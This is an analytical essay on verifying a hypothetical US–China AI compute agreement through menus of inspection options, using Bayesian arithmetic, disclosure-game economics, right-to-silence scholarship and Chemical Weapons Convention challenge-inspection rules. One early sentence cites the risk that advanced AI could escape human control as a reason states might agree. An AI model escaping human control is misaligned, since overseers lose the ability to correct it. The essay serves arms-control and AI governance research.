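# Menus of disclosure options in arms inspections and AI compute agreements

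## What a refused inspection shows, and why offering alternatives changes it

A state that refuses an arms inspection may be cheating, or it may be protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement, and the side asking for access often cannot tell which. A menu of disclosure options can reduce this doubt by letting the state answer the same question in several ways, such as a full visit, a visit with unrelated equipment covered, a signed report produced by the hardware itself, or a mathematical proof that reveals only the disputed fact. A state with lawful secrets should find at least one of these acceptable. If it refuses them all, protecting secrets becomes a less likely explanation.

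Negotiators have written alternatives of this kind into chemical and nuclear agreements, and researchers have designed tools for checking AI development that could serve as options. No published scheme seems to offer these tools as a menu of alternatives.

### Why states might count computing power

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes large-scale use of compute to mean thousands of specialised AI chips working for several months.

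An agreement might single out training compute because it is hard to hide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls compute a warning indicator that the parties would have to revise as the technology changes, and does not treat it as a measure of what a model can do. Better training methods can let a run below the limit produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent, and some models gain abilities from extra computation when they answer, with no new training run.

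Baker and colleagues argue that rival states have a motive for an agreement because they share the risks that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escape human control. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so each wants to see that the other is holding back too. An agreement could cap training compute or require states to declare large training runs in advance. Daley considers advance declaration weaker but still useful, since both sides keep developing AI and neither is taken by surprise. Even that appeals only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a state that thought it was about to win outright would have little reason to give warning.

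Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is the inspected state for its own data centres and the verifier for its rival's, though it may share the verifier's job with the rival through a joint body. States dislike being inspected because the cluster that trains AI models may also do intelligence analysis or military work, and an inspector checking the training may learn about that other work.

The same dilemma arose in negotiations over nuclear testing. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, where they could also spy. As Daley recounts, the two sides had other differences too, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover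 underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have announced nothing close to an inspection clause. At a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

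Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and have the two countries alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving it. The public knows of this from Bessent's account to CNBC, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans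 in charge of military AI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The prospects for anything more intrusive look poor for now. Trump told his Shenzhen audience that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the dialogue to produce, at most, an incident notification system. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, thought even this channel would last only if the two sides protected the sensitive information it carried. Inspections would put far more such information at risk.

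CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that American firms including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. The accord is domestic and gives no foreign government access. This discussion covers only the United States and China, so a drafter working for other states would need to check their agreements separately.

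### A suspected run at a known data centre

An agreement on compute is still hypothetical, but Daley describes a usable example. In his reference case, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that exceeds a set quantity of computation on covered chips, and neither may carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach.

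Suppose, adapting this case, that two rival states have such an agreement and the secretariat is the verifier. Its records suggest that most of the chips at one data centre worked together on something for eight weeks. Both sides know the site's location and size, but the host state declared nothing. The verifier asks whether the site carried out a training run above the threshold during those weeks. It may have, but the chips may equally have been simulating weapons, analysing intercepted messages, serving paying customers, or training several smaller models that each stayed under the limit. The agreement allows all of these other uses, and the host may badly want to keep any of them private.

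A menu of disclosure options helps only with known sites, because a verifier cannot offer a state several ways to answer questions about a building the verifier has not found. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known data centres as a separate task from finding hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues mention, in a footnote, two ways to treat a host state that refuses to cooperate with an inspection. The agreement can define non-cooperation as a procedural breach in its own right, so no one has to guess what happened inside the building. Or the parties can presume that the state is hiding a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption treats refusal as evidence of a violation, and simple arithmetic shows when that is fair.

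### What the refusal proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a refusing state is in violation:

P(violation | refusal) = P(refusal | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(refusal)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term, P(refusal), includes both violating and compliant states that refuse. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends mainly on how many compliant states refuse.

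Nobody has measured the rates in this example, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 10% of the states that receive a question like this one are violating. That is presumably a higher share than among all states, since the verifier asks only when something looks wrong. Suppose also that 95% of violators refuse, and that when the verifier offers only full access, 60% of compliant states refuse too because they have secrets on site.

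Out of 1,000 such questions, 100 go to violators, of whom 95 refuse, and 900 go to compliant states, of whom 540 refuse. Violators therefore account for 95 of the 635 refusals, or about 15%. A refusal raises the verifier's estimate of the probability that the host is a violator only from 10% to about 15%.

If the verifier instead offers a menu good enough that only 3% of compliant states refuse every option (the innocent refusal rate), compliant states refuse 27 times, while violators still refuse 95 times. About 78% of the 122 refusals then come from violators, so the same refusal by a host is now strong evidence of a violation.

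The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and varies only the innocent refusal rate.

| Innocent refusal rate | Refusals by violators, per 1,000 questions | Refusals by compliant states, per 1,000 questions | Chance that a refusing state is violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| 30% | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 3% | 95 | 27 | 78% |
| 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |

Most of the gain from offering alternatives comes once innocent refusals are already rare. Cutting the innocent refusal rate from 60% to 30% raises the probability that a refusing state is cheating by only 11 percentage points, whereas cutting it from 10% to 3% raises it by 27. A menu that suits half of the reluctant but honest states is therefore worth less than half as much as one that suits nearly all of them. The last few lawful objections, the awkward ones from unusual sites, deserve more of a drafter's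 attention than their number suggests.

The 78% figure also depends on the other two assumptions. If only 1% of the questioned states are violating, the probability that a refusal indicates a violation is about 24% with the same menu, so a verifier that asks questions with little reason for suspicion will get weak evidence from refusals, however good its menu. The assumption that violators keep refusing is more fragile, because if an option is lax enough for violators to pass, some will choose it. If only half of violators refuse, that probability is still fairly high, at about 65%, but 50 violators in every 1,000 questions now accept an option and may get a clean result, up from five. The 78% is therefore useful only if a violator would fail every option on the menu.

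And even at 78%, 27 of the 122 refusing states have done nothing wrong.

### When silence gives the answer away

Economists already had a stronger result than this, called unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a version of it in 1981, and Milgrom (1981) published another in *Good News and Bad News*. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) summarises the result as saying that a party who can prove any true claim will end up revealing everything, even though nothing forces it to speak.

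Suppose the largest run at the data centre reached 20, 40, 60, 80 or 120 per cent of the threshold, and the verifier thinks each figure equally likely. The host knows the true figure, can easily prove it, and wants the verifier's estimate to be as low as possible. If hosts always kept quiet, the verifier would estimate the average, 64. A host at 20, 40 or 60 can lower that estimate by proving its figure, so only hosts at 80 or 120 would stay silent. The verifier would then estimate 100 for a silent host, which gives the host at 80 a reason to prove its figure too. Only the host at 120 stays silent, so the verifier can infer from a host's silence that its run exceeded the threshold.

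This did not depend on hosts being honest, because each acted in its own interest. An innocent host would have spoken, so the verifier could correctly infer that a silent host was guilty.

This breaks down when the host has secrets to protect. Suppose the host can prove its figure only by opening the whole site, and minds this as much as a 60-point rise in the verifier's estimate. A host whose figure is 20 would lower the estimate by only 44 points by proving it, so it keeps quiet. Every other host does the same, and the verifier's estimate stays at 64. As in the 15% case, innocent and guilty hosts behave alike when proof is too burdensome.

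Now suppose the loss from proving innocence drops to 10 points. The chain runs again all the way to the host at 80, which gains 20 points by speaking and loses 10. Proof can therefore involve some loss, as long as it is smaller than what an innocent state gains by clearing its name, and that gain depends in part on the penalties that follow a refusal. A menu tries to bring the loss down to that level by offering several methods, because states guard different things, and a method that reveals almost nothing sensitive about one host may be unacceptable to another. Each state needs only one option with a small enough loss. Grossman and Milgrom did not write about inspections, so applying their result here is an extrapolation, but the logic carries over.

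Making disclosure less burdensome is not enough if the honest party has nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who can learn the quality of a product. If the seller always knows the quality, buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad product. But if the seller's information is occasionally inconclusive, a seller with a bad product can keep quiet and pass for one who never found out. Jiang credits Ronald Dye's 1985 work with the general point that unravelling fails when the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. The same problem arises when a data centre's operator kept no usable logs for the eight weeks. Its government may be innocent and still unable to use most of the options, and a violator can make the same claim about missing logs. Nothing the verifier offers afterwards can restore the records, so the duty to keep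 tamper-evident records in Daley's case has to apply before any question arises.

Jiang studies another way that proof can fall short. A new hedge fund trades with its own money before it takes in outside investors. Because those investors do not know when the trading began, the manager can drop the early, bad months and show only the later record. However long that record is, there might be an earlier stretch the investors have not seen, so some suspicion remains. A state could do the same with a data centre by handing over genuine logs for only some of the chips or some of the weeks. The verifier therefore has to specify the site and the dates in its question, and an option is worth offering only if it accounts for every covered chip in the building for all eight weeks.

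## When a menu of options separates compliant states from violators

In the example of the five hosts, silence was damning because a host could always prove its figure and the proof was never wrong. With real checks, a compliant state sometimes fails and a violator sometimes passes. Whether refusing every option still suggests that a state is a violator then depends on how the penalty for refusing compares with the penalty for accepting an option and failing.

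### Two limits on the penalty for refusing

Suppose the verifier asks about the eight weeks at the data centre and offers a menu. Three numbers describe each option:

- The secrecy cost, c, measures how much the state minds what the option would reveal about its lawful work. It differs from state to state.
- The false-alarm rate, a, is the chance that a compliant state fails the check.
- The missed-violation rate, b, is the chance that a violator passes it.

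F is the loss a state suffers when it fails a check, for example through sanctions or because its rival stops observing the agreement. R is the loss it suffers when it refuses every option. All losses are in the same units, and a state that passes a check loses only the secrecy cost.

A compliant state that accepts an option loses c in secrecy and fails with a small probability a, so its expected loss is c + aF. It accepts if this loss is below R for at least one option. A violator fails with probability 1 − b, so its expected loss is c + (1 − b)F, and it refuses if this loss is above R for every option.

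A refusal therefore identifies violators only when R lies between two limits. The lower limit is the loss that the most reluctant honest state expects from the option it minds least, because R must be high enough to make that state accept an option. The upper limit is the smallest loss that any violator expects from any option. If R is above that limit, at least one violator would rather risk a check than refuse.

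Adding an option can never raise either limit, because it gives both compliant states and violators another choice. Drafters should look for options that reduce the lower limit a lot and the upper limit only a little.

### A worked menu

With F set at 100, R is a percentage of the penalty for failing a check. This example has two kinds of state, and all the inputs are invented. A secretive state trains models on the same machines that do its military work. An open state rents its machines to ordinary businesses and has little to hide. The menu offers full access, managed access (a visit with unrelated equipment covered) and a cryptographic proof that the run stayed under the threshold. The proof has the highest missed-violation rate because we assume it relies on records a violator may have doctored.

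| Option | Secrecy cost (secretive / open) | False alarms | Missed violations | Expected loss if compliant (secretive / open) | Expected loss if violating (secretive / open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 60 / 5 | 1% | 5% | 61 / 6 | 155 / 100 |
| Managed access | 25 / 4 | 3% | 20% | 28 / 7 | 105 / 84 |
| Proof | 5 / 5 | 2% | 30% | 7 / 7 | 75 / 75 |

If full access is the only option, the penalty for refusal, R, must be between 61 and 100. Below 61, the secretive compliant state refuses, and above 100, an open violator would rather risk inspection than refuse. The parties would therefore have to punish a state merely for refusing with more than three-fifths of the penalty for a failed check. Adding managed access moves the limits to 28 and 84. With all three options, the limits are 7 and 75, so a penalty of 10 is enough.

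Suppose R is 40 and the verifier sends 1,000 questions in the same proportions as before, 100 to violators and 900 to compliant states, with half of each group secretive. If the verifier offers only full access, 450 secretive compliant states refuse along with all 100 violators, so 18% of refusals come from violators. If it offers all three options, only violators refuse.

The gap between the limits also grows, from 39 points to 68. This matters because nobody can set R precisely. R consists of sanctions, lost trade and damaged reputation, most of which other governments decide after the event.

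The menu helps most when the penalty for failing is small, as it may well be between powerful states. If F is 20, full access alone cannot separate the two groups at any level of R, because the secretive compliant state refuses it until R passes 60, while an open violator starts to risk inspection at 24. F would have to exceed about 59 for any value of R to work. With the full menu and F at 20, a narrow range of R, from 5.4 to 19, still separates them.

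With these numbers, the proof alone gives the same two limits as the full menu, 7 and 75. Full access saves the open state only one point, and neither kind of state would choose managed access. A menu is better than its best single option only if different options suit different states. Suppose a third kind of state would have to run foreign cryptographic software on its most sensitive machines to produce the proof, and counts that as a loss of 50. Its other secrecy losses are the same as the secretive state's. If the proof is the only option, this state accepts only when R exceeds 52. If managed access is also on offer, an R of 28 is enough. The verifier does not know in advance which kind of state it is dealing with, so it has to offer both options.

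Once the third kind of state exists, though, the proof no longer reduces the lower limit, but it still reduces the upper limit from 84 to 75. It also spares the ordinary secretive state 21 points of loss. A drafter would have to decide whether that benefit justifies giving violators an easier test.

### When the penalty is too high

If R rises to 90, full access alone still works, because 90 lies between 61 and 100. Every compliant state lets the inspectors in and every violator refuses. With all three options available, all 100 violators choose the proof, because they lose 75 on average by accepting it and 90 by refusing. About 30 of them pass and escape detection.

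The verifier can now learn only from the checks and from which option each state picked. Open compliant states choose full access, where they expect to lose 6 instead of 7, so 450 secretive compliant states and 100 violators choose the proof. Of the 79 states that fail it, 70 are violators, so a failure is still strong evidence of a violation. Of the 471 that pass, 30 are violators, or about 6%.

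Choosing the proof is mildly suspicious, since 18% of the states that choose it are violating, compared with 10% of all states questioned. The verifier may be tempted to act on this, but doing so would make choosing the proof more damaging for honest secretive states too, and they would lose the protection the menu was supposed to give them.

The model also allows each state only one attempt. If a state could fail the proof without consequence and then try managed access, a violator's chance of passing would rise from 30% to 44%.

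The penalty also has to deter, so a lower R is not always better. A government deciding whether to start an illegal run will consider what it would lose once the verifier asks, which is the smaller of R and the loss it expects from its easiest option. With the full menu, this can never exceed 75, however harsh the penalty for refusing. With full access alone, it could reach 100 for an open state. At an R of 10, the menu identifies every violator but hardly punishes any of them. It is therefore sensible to set R somewhat below 75, with a margin for errors in the estimates.

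A drafter who wants a harsher penalty for refusing has to raise the upper limit first. They can do this by making the weakest option harder to cheat or by raising F. Doubling F to 200 moves the limits from 7 and 75 to 9 and 145. The upper limit rises much more than the lower one because honest states rarely fail and violators usually do.

### The argument over the right to silence

Lawyers have long debated a similar question about the right to silence. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that the right protects innocent suspects who never use it, because it gives guilty suspects a better option than lying. If a jury may treat silence as a sign of guilt, guilty suspects will invent stories like those that innocent people tell. Jurors will then trust all such stories less, and an innocent person who cannot corroborate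 hers may go to prison. They were responding to Jeremy Bentham, who held in the 1820s that the right helps only criminals, since innocent suspects are eager to explain themselves.

In their model, the police hold a suspect on circumstantial evidence. An honest witness has met the suspect once, but may confuse the crime with some innocent occasion. The suspect must choose whether to talk or stay silent before learning what the witness will report, so the witness may contradict a lie.

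The result depends on the strength of the circumstantial evidence. When it is weak, juries acquit the innocent anyway and the right to silence helps only the guilty, as Bentham said. When it is strong, a silent suspect is certain to be convicted, so the guilty do not stay silent and sometimes confess for a small reduction in sentence. The right protects the innocent only in the intermediate case, where the evidence could convict an innocent person whom the witness cannot tell apart from the culprit, yet leaves a silent suspect some chance of acquittal. If suspects in this case have no right to silence, the guilty lie and the jury sometimes convicts that innocent person. The right leads the guilty to stay silent instead, so the jury can believe anyone who offers a story consistent with the witness.

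Removing the right to silence has a similar effect to raising R above the upper limit. Violators move to the weakest check, so an honest state's pass is weaker evidence that it is complying. At an R of 90, 6% of the states that passed the proof were violators, compared with none at an R of 40.

A court tells the jury to draw no conclusion from silence, while a verifier offers a menu so that it can draw one from a refusal. The discount still applies, so a state that refuses a check must lose less than one that fails it, even when everyone can guess why it refused.

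The sharpest criticism concerned the facts. Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, points out that 80 to 90 per cent of suspects questioned in the United States talk to the police despite the right to silence. About 46 per cent deny guilt or say nothing incriminating, almost four times as many as stay silent. Unless the police question a great many innocent people, many of the guilty must be lying, so the right does not stop them from mixing with the innocent. Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, thinks lying is often rational because a successful lie can turn the police towards someone else, or get the suspect released with time to destroy evidence or flee. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, reports that the best data reject competing models but not his own. Stein (2008), in a reply to critics also called *The Right to Silence Helps the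 Innocent*, defends the theory on empirical and methodological grounds.

Bibas's point matters for inspections whether or not he is right about police stations. A violator that passes a check gains time to finish its run or move the model out of the building. If a clean result is worth an extra 50 to a violator, its expected loss from the proof falls from 75 to 60, since it passes 30% of the time. The upper limit on R falls with it, so an R of 70, which looked safe, would no longer separate violators from compliant states.

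Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, drops a different assumption of Seidmann and Stein's model, that the evidence never contradicts an innocent suspect who tells the truth. Innocent people misremember things and do badly under cross-examination, and Leshem finds that some of them would also rather stay silent. This could explain why some suspects in England still said nothing after the law there restricted the right to silence in 1994.

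In the inspection model, the term aF represents Leshem's worry. If the proof gave a false alarm 30% of the time instead of 2%, the secretive compliant state would expect to lose 35 by choosing it. The state would choose managed access instead, or refuse the whole menu if R were below 28.

Leshem also finds that the right to silence makes juries less accurate overall, because it stops them from using information they have. Seidmann and Stein concede that in one version of their model, the harm from acquitting more guilty people outweighs the right's benefits, but the opposite is true in a version where crimes differ in severity.

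Mialon (2005), in *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment*, concludes that a right to silence can improve welfare only if juries are unduly harsh on defendants. A rival state seems more likely than a jury to be unduly harsh, which is a reason for an agreement to cap the penalty for refusing. But the cap has to be credible. According to a working paper, *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005), the right changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are certain that the court will respect it. Otherwise, the guilty prefer to claim innocence. A government that suspects its rival will ignore the cap would have the same reason to gamble on the weakest option.

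### Rewards for passing and checks at random

The model so far includes only punishments. Economists who study screening, which means offering choices so that people with different private information choose differently, have found that rewards can produce much of this separation.

*Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection* (Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann, 2024) combines a screening menu with inspection. A government wants to buy something from a supplier whose unit cost it does not know. For each cost the supplier might report, the government announces a quantity, a payment and a probability of inspection. An inspection is expensive but reveals the true cost, and the supplier can walk away at any point, even after an inspection.

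Under the best scheme for the government, it never inspects any report with certainty, because a lower probability saves money and can still keep suppliers honest. A supplier that isn't inspected gets back only the cost it reported, while one whose report an inspection confirms also receives a bonus. The bonus therefore rewards only honest reports. However cheap inspections are, though, the government still buys too little from high-cost suppliers.

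An arms agreement could include the same kind of bonus. Suppose a state that passes a check gains 20, perhaps because its rival relaxes some trade restriction. A compliant state gets the bonus nearly every time, while a violator that takes the proof gets it only 30% of the time. With full access alone, the limits move from 61 and 100 to about 41 and 99. With the full menu, the upper limit falls only from 75 to 69, and the lower limit drops below zero, so compliant states would accept an option even if refusing carried no penalty. But a state might then try to look suspicious to get the bonus.

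Random checks could also ease the secrecy problem. Suppose the verifier tosses a coin after a state accepts an option and carries out the check only on heads. This halves the expected loss for both the honest state and the violator. If full access is the only option, the limits become 30.5 and 50, so a milder penalty for refusing is enough, but the gap between the limits narrows and deterrence weakens.

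All these results depend on the supplier's freedom to walk away. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann note that if nothing capped the supplier's losses, the government could get everything it wanted at almost no cost by inspecting very rarely and punishing lies without limit. Sovereign states can also walk away from agreements, so a drafter cannot make up for weak checks with unlimited threats.

Their government can also pay as much as it likes, whereas rival states may have little to offer each other. Khalfan's *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (2023) rules out payments. In its model, a funding body decides whether to support an applicant, who wants the grant whatever the quality of the project. When the best rule distinguishes between applicants, it sorts them into two groups. The body inspects every applicant who reports good prospects and funds only those whose results are good enough. It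 never inspects those who report poor prospects, but gives them a small chance of a grant. That chance keeps weak applicants from posing as strong ones, just as a mild penalty for refusing checks leads violators to refuse them.

Khalfan's applicants are also unsure how good their own projects are. A government may be just as unsure what a private laboratory ran on its chips. If so, it may fear a check even though it has not knowingly broken any rule, and its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation.

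### When violators can pass for some honest states

In these models an inspection reveals the truth. Economists who study evidence consider cases in which each party can fake some claims but not others.

According to the revelation principle, a standard theorem, a designer who can achieve an outcome with complicated rules can also achieve it by asking each party for the truth, under rules that make honesty the best answer. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with first noticing, in 1986, that the principle can fail when the parties have evidence.

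Suppose one option measures the largest run at the data centre with an error that a determined host can exploit. A host at 120% of the threshold can pass for one at 80%, and a host at 80% can pass for one at 40%, but a host at 120% cannot pass for one at 40%. If the verifier clears any host that shows 80% or less, it also clears the violator. If it clears only hosts that show 40%, it stops the violator but still clears the compliant host at 80%, which can understate its figure. No rule that collected true figures could do as well, because the host at 120% could claim to be at 80% and be treated the same way as a host that truthfully reported 80%.

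Green and Laffont showed that the problem disappears under a condition called nested range. Under this condition, if host A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. Measurement errors easily break it, because the small differences between A and B and between B and C can add up to one too large to be mistaken for error. A drafter should therefore expect to set the passing mark some way below the legal threshold, and to explain to honest states near the threshold how they will pass.

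Perez-Richet and Skreta describe a related result from Jesse Bull and Joel Watson's 2007 work, among others. Under a condition called normality, the designer loses nothing by asking each party for the fullest evidence it has. The result does not justify demanding full access from everyone, because it assumes that parties can show their evidence without harm to themselves. Menus are offered precisely because disclosure can expose secrets. A verifier that accepts managed access chooses to see less than the host could show, and misses some violations as a result.

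Perez-Richet and Skreta's model allows for lies that take money or effort, as when parents submit false addresses to get their children into favoured schools or doctors escalate treatment to move patients up a transplant list. In an inspection, b therefore depends on the violator as well as the option, because a violator that spends more on forging its records will pass more often. The 30% for the proof should be an estimate of how often a government with a large budget and a strong motive would pass. If engineers measured it against a careless cheat, the true upper limit would be lower than 75.

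### The verifier has to keep its promises

Nearly all of these schemes rely on a verifier that announces its rules and then follows them, even when it would rather not. This is the assumption most likely to fail in agreements between states.

In the worked example, with R at 40 and all three options available, only honest states accept a check. About 14 of the 900 fail one despite being innocent. A verifier that understands this will not want to punish them. But if it doesn't punish them, failing a check has no consequence, and violators will start choosing the proof.

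By contrast, the verifier will want to treat states that refuse as harshly as if it had proved the violation, because all of them are violators. That would push R to 100, well above the upper limit of 75, and violators would again take the proof. If the verifier always acted on its latest beliefs, compliant states and violators would stop choosing different options, and those beliefs would no longer be correct. The parties therefore have to fix both penalties in advance and apply them even when they would prefer to be more lenient with states they think innocent and harsher with states they think guilty.

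This is hard to ask of any government, though real cases would be less clear-cut. Some violators would misjudge their chances and accept a check, so a failed check would be some evidence of a violation. Some compliant states would also refuse checks.

*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh 2026) studies which of a regulator's promises matter most. The regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how clean its technology is. She cannot pay the firm, but she can inspect it at a cost, and the firm can shut down or leave. If she can fully commit to her promises, she inspects some firms at random and lets the honest ones pollute a little more than she would like. If she cannot, this reward is the first promise she can no longer credibly make, because once she knows the firm's technology she would rather impose the strict limit.

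Ahmadzadeh finds that a regulator who can commit only to the limits she will set still does as well as under the best scheme without random inspection. She can announce a limit so strict for any uninspected firm in a given group that the firm would reject it. She then gains nothing by skipping the inspection, so she carries it out. If she can commit only to an inspection policy, she does no better and sometimes worse, because she has to inspect some firms that she would rather have excluded. If she promises only to inspect any firm that asks, she does as well as under the best scheme without random inspection, provided that scheme excludes no firm.

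If the result applies to states, promises about consequences matter more than promises about when to inspect. An agreement should set the consequences of passing, failing or refusing a check before it sets how often inspectors may visit. It should also let a state under suspicion demand a check, which protects honest states from a verifier that would rather leave an accusation unresolved.

Ahmadzadeh lists reasons why commitment can fail: courts may be biased, contracts may leave gaps, it is hard to tell whether a regulator has kept a promise to act at random, and political pressure may lead it to break a promise. These problems are worse between rival powers, which have no court above them. Reputation can help when a regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly. A reciprocal agreement has a somewhat similar effect, because a verifier that ignores the agreed penalties this year may be the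 inspected state next year.

The inspected state must also know what the promise is. In the model in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), a player who moves first loses all the advantage of moving first if the other side observes the move with even slight noise. The model is very simple, but it suggests that vague warnings of "serious consequences" will not work as R.

Commitment does not always matter. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's 2006 finding that a listener who decides whether to grant a request based on hard evidence gains nothing by committing to a rule beforehand, because its best rule is one it would want to follow anyway. But a verifier has to carry out punishments it may regret, while such a listener only says yes or no. In Khalfan's model, a funding body that is less able to commit does worse and gives more grants to applicants with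 poor prospects.

### Disclosure on condition

Some researchers try to build commitment into the players themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer programs that can inspect one another. Earlier work had shown that such programs can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma by making their own choices depend on each other's commitments. In that dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat. The earlier work mostly left out private information, and DiGiovanni and Clifton add a device that lets a program disclose what it knows only if the other program meets a condition.

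DiGiovanni and Clifton then prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain. It gives conditions under which the players can, without a mediator, reach an efficient outcome, one that neither could improve on without harming the other even after all the private facts are known. The paper also shows how to write programs that behave this way, at least approximately.

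In the inspection model, conditional disclosure would lower c, the secrecy cost. A secretive state fears full access partly because of what its rival will do with the information. If that fear accounted for half of the state's secrecy cost of 60, being able to disclose only to a rival bound not to misuse the information would reduce the lower limit for full access alone from 61 to 31.

Governments cannot read each other's intentions as programs read code, so whole states cannot do anything close to this. A narrow version might be possible with two monitoring programs whose code both sides had examined. The programs would exchange findings only if each had findings to give, so neither state would reveal anything first. The penalties for failing and refusing would still depend on politicians keeping their word.

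## Alternatives to full access in chemical and nuclear inspections

At least three international agreements let a host settle an inspector's question by some means other than full access: the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1990s protocol that widened nuclear inspectors' powers, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. None of them offers a fixed menu. The host proposes a substitute when the need arises, so the drafters had to decide who could reject it and how long negotiations could last.

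### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, including sites that state never declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created, carries out the inspection. The accused state has no right to refuse, as Bertha (2021) explains in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Only the Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection, and only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

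Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rules for these inspections. The accusing state draws a "requested perimeter" around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and has 24 hours after their arrival to accept the perimeter or propose another. The alternative must enclose the requested perimeter and should normally stay close to it, so the host can temporarily keep the inspectors further back but cannot exclude a building from the request. If the two sides disagree, the host must still bring the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of arrival. They can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the alternative perimeter becomes final.

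A host gains little by stalling, even though this arrangement seems to reward it. The host owes access to the area inside the requested perimeter whichever perimeter is adopted, and paragraph 39 gives it no more than 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country. That limit is the sum of the 36-hour and 72-hour periods, so a host that argues about the perimeter until the last minute has no time left to negotiate access inside it.

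The inspectors watch the exits in the meantime. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves. When the team reaches the perimeter, it takes over and can photograph the traffic, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide. Staff and their private cars may leave without inspection. That exemption matters little when the evidence is a stock of shells, but staff could carry a data centre's records out in a pocket.

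Inspections start sooner at sites the state has already declared. The host generally has to use the declared boundary and bring the team there within 24 hours, and at most of these sites the briefing and planning before entry can take no more than three hours. The time saved is a good reason to settle a site's boundary before anyone suspects a violation there.

### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

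Paragraph 41 obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. It also lets the host take measures needed to protect national security, but forbids it to use that right to hide a violation. Inspectors cannot enforce this last rule on site, because they cannot force their way in when they suspect that a security claim is false.

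Under paragraph 42 of the treaty, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means" of clearing up the concern. Under paragraph 49, a host that has covered an object or closed off a building must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or building has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Paragraph 50 suggests ways to do this, such as lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

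Paragraph 48 lists measures the host may take to protect its secrets. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off data displays
- limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists
- let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all
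- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

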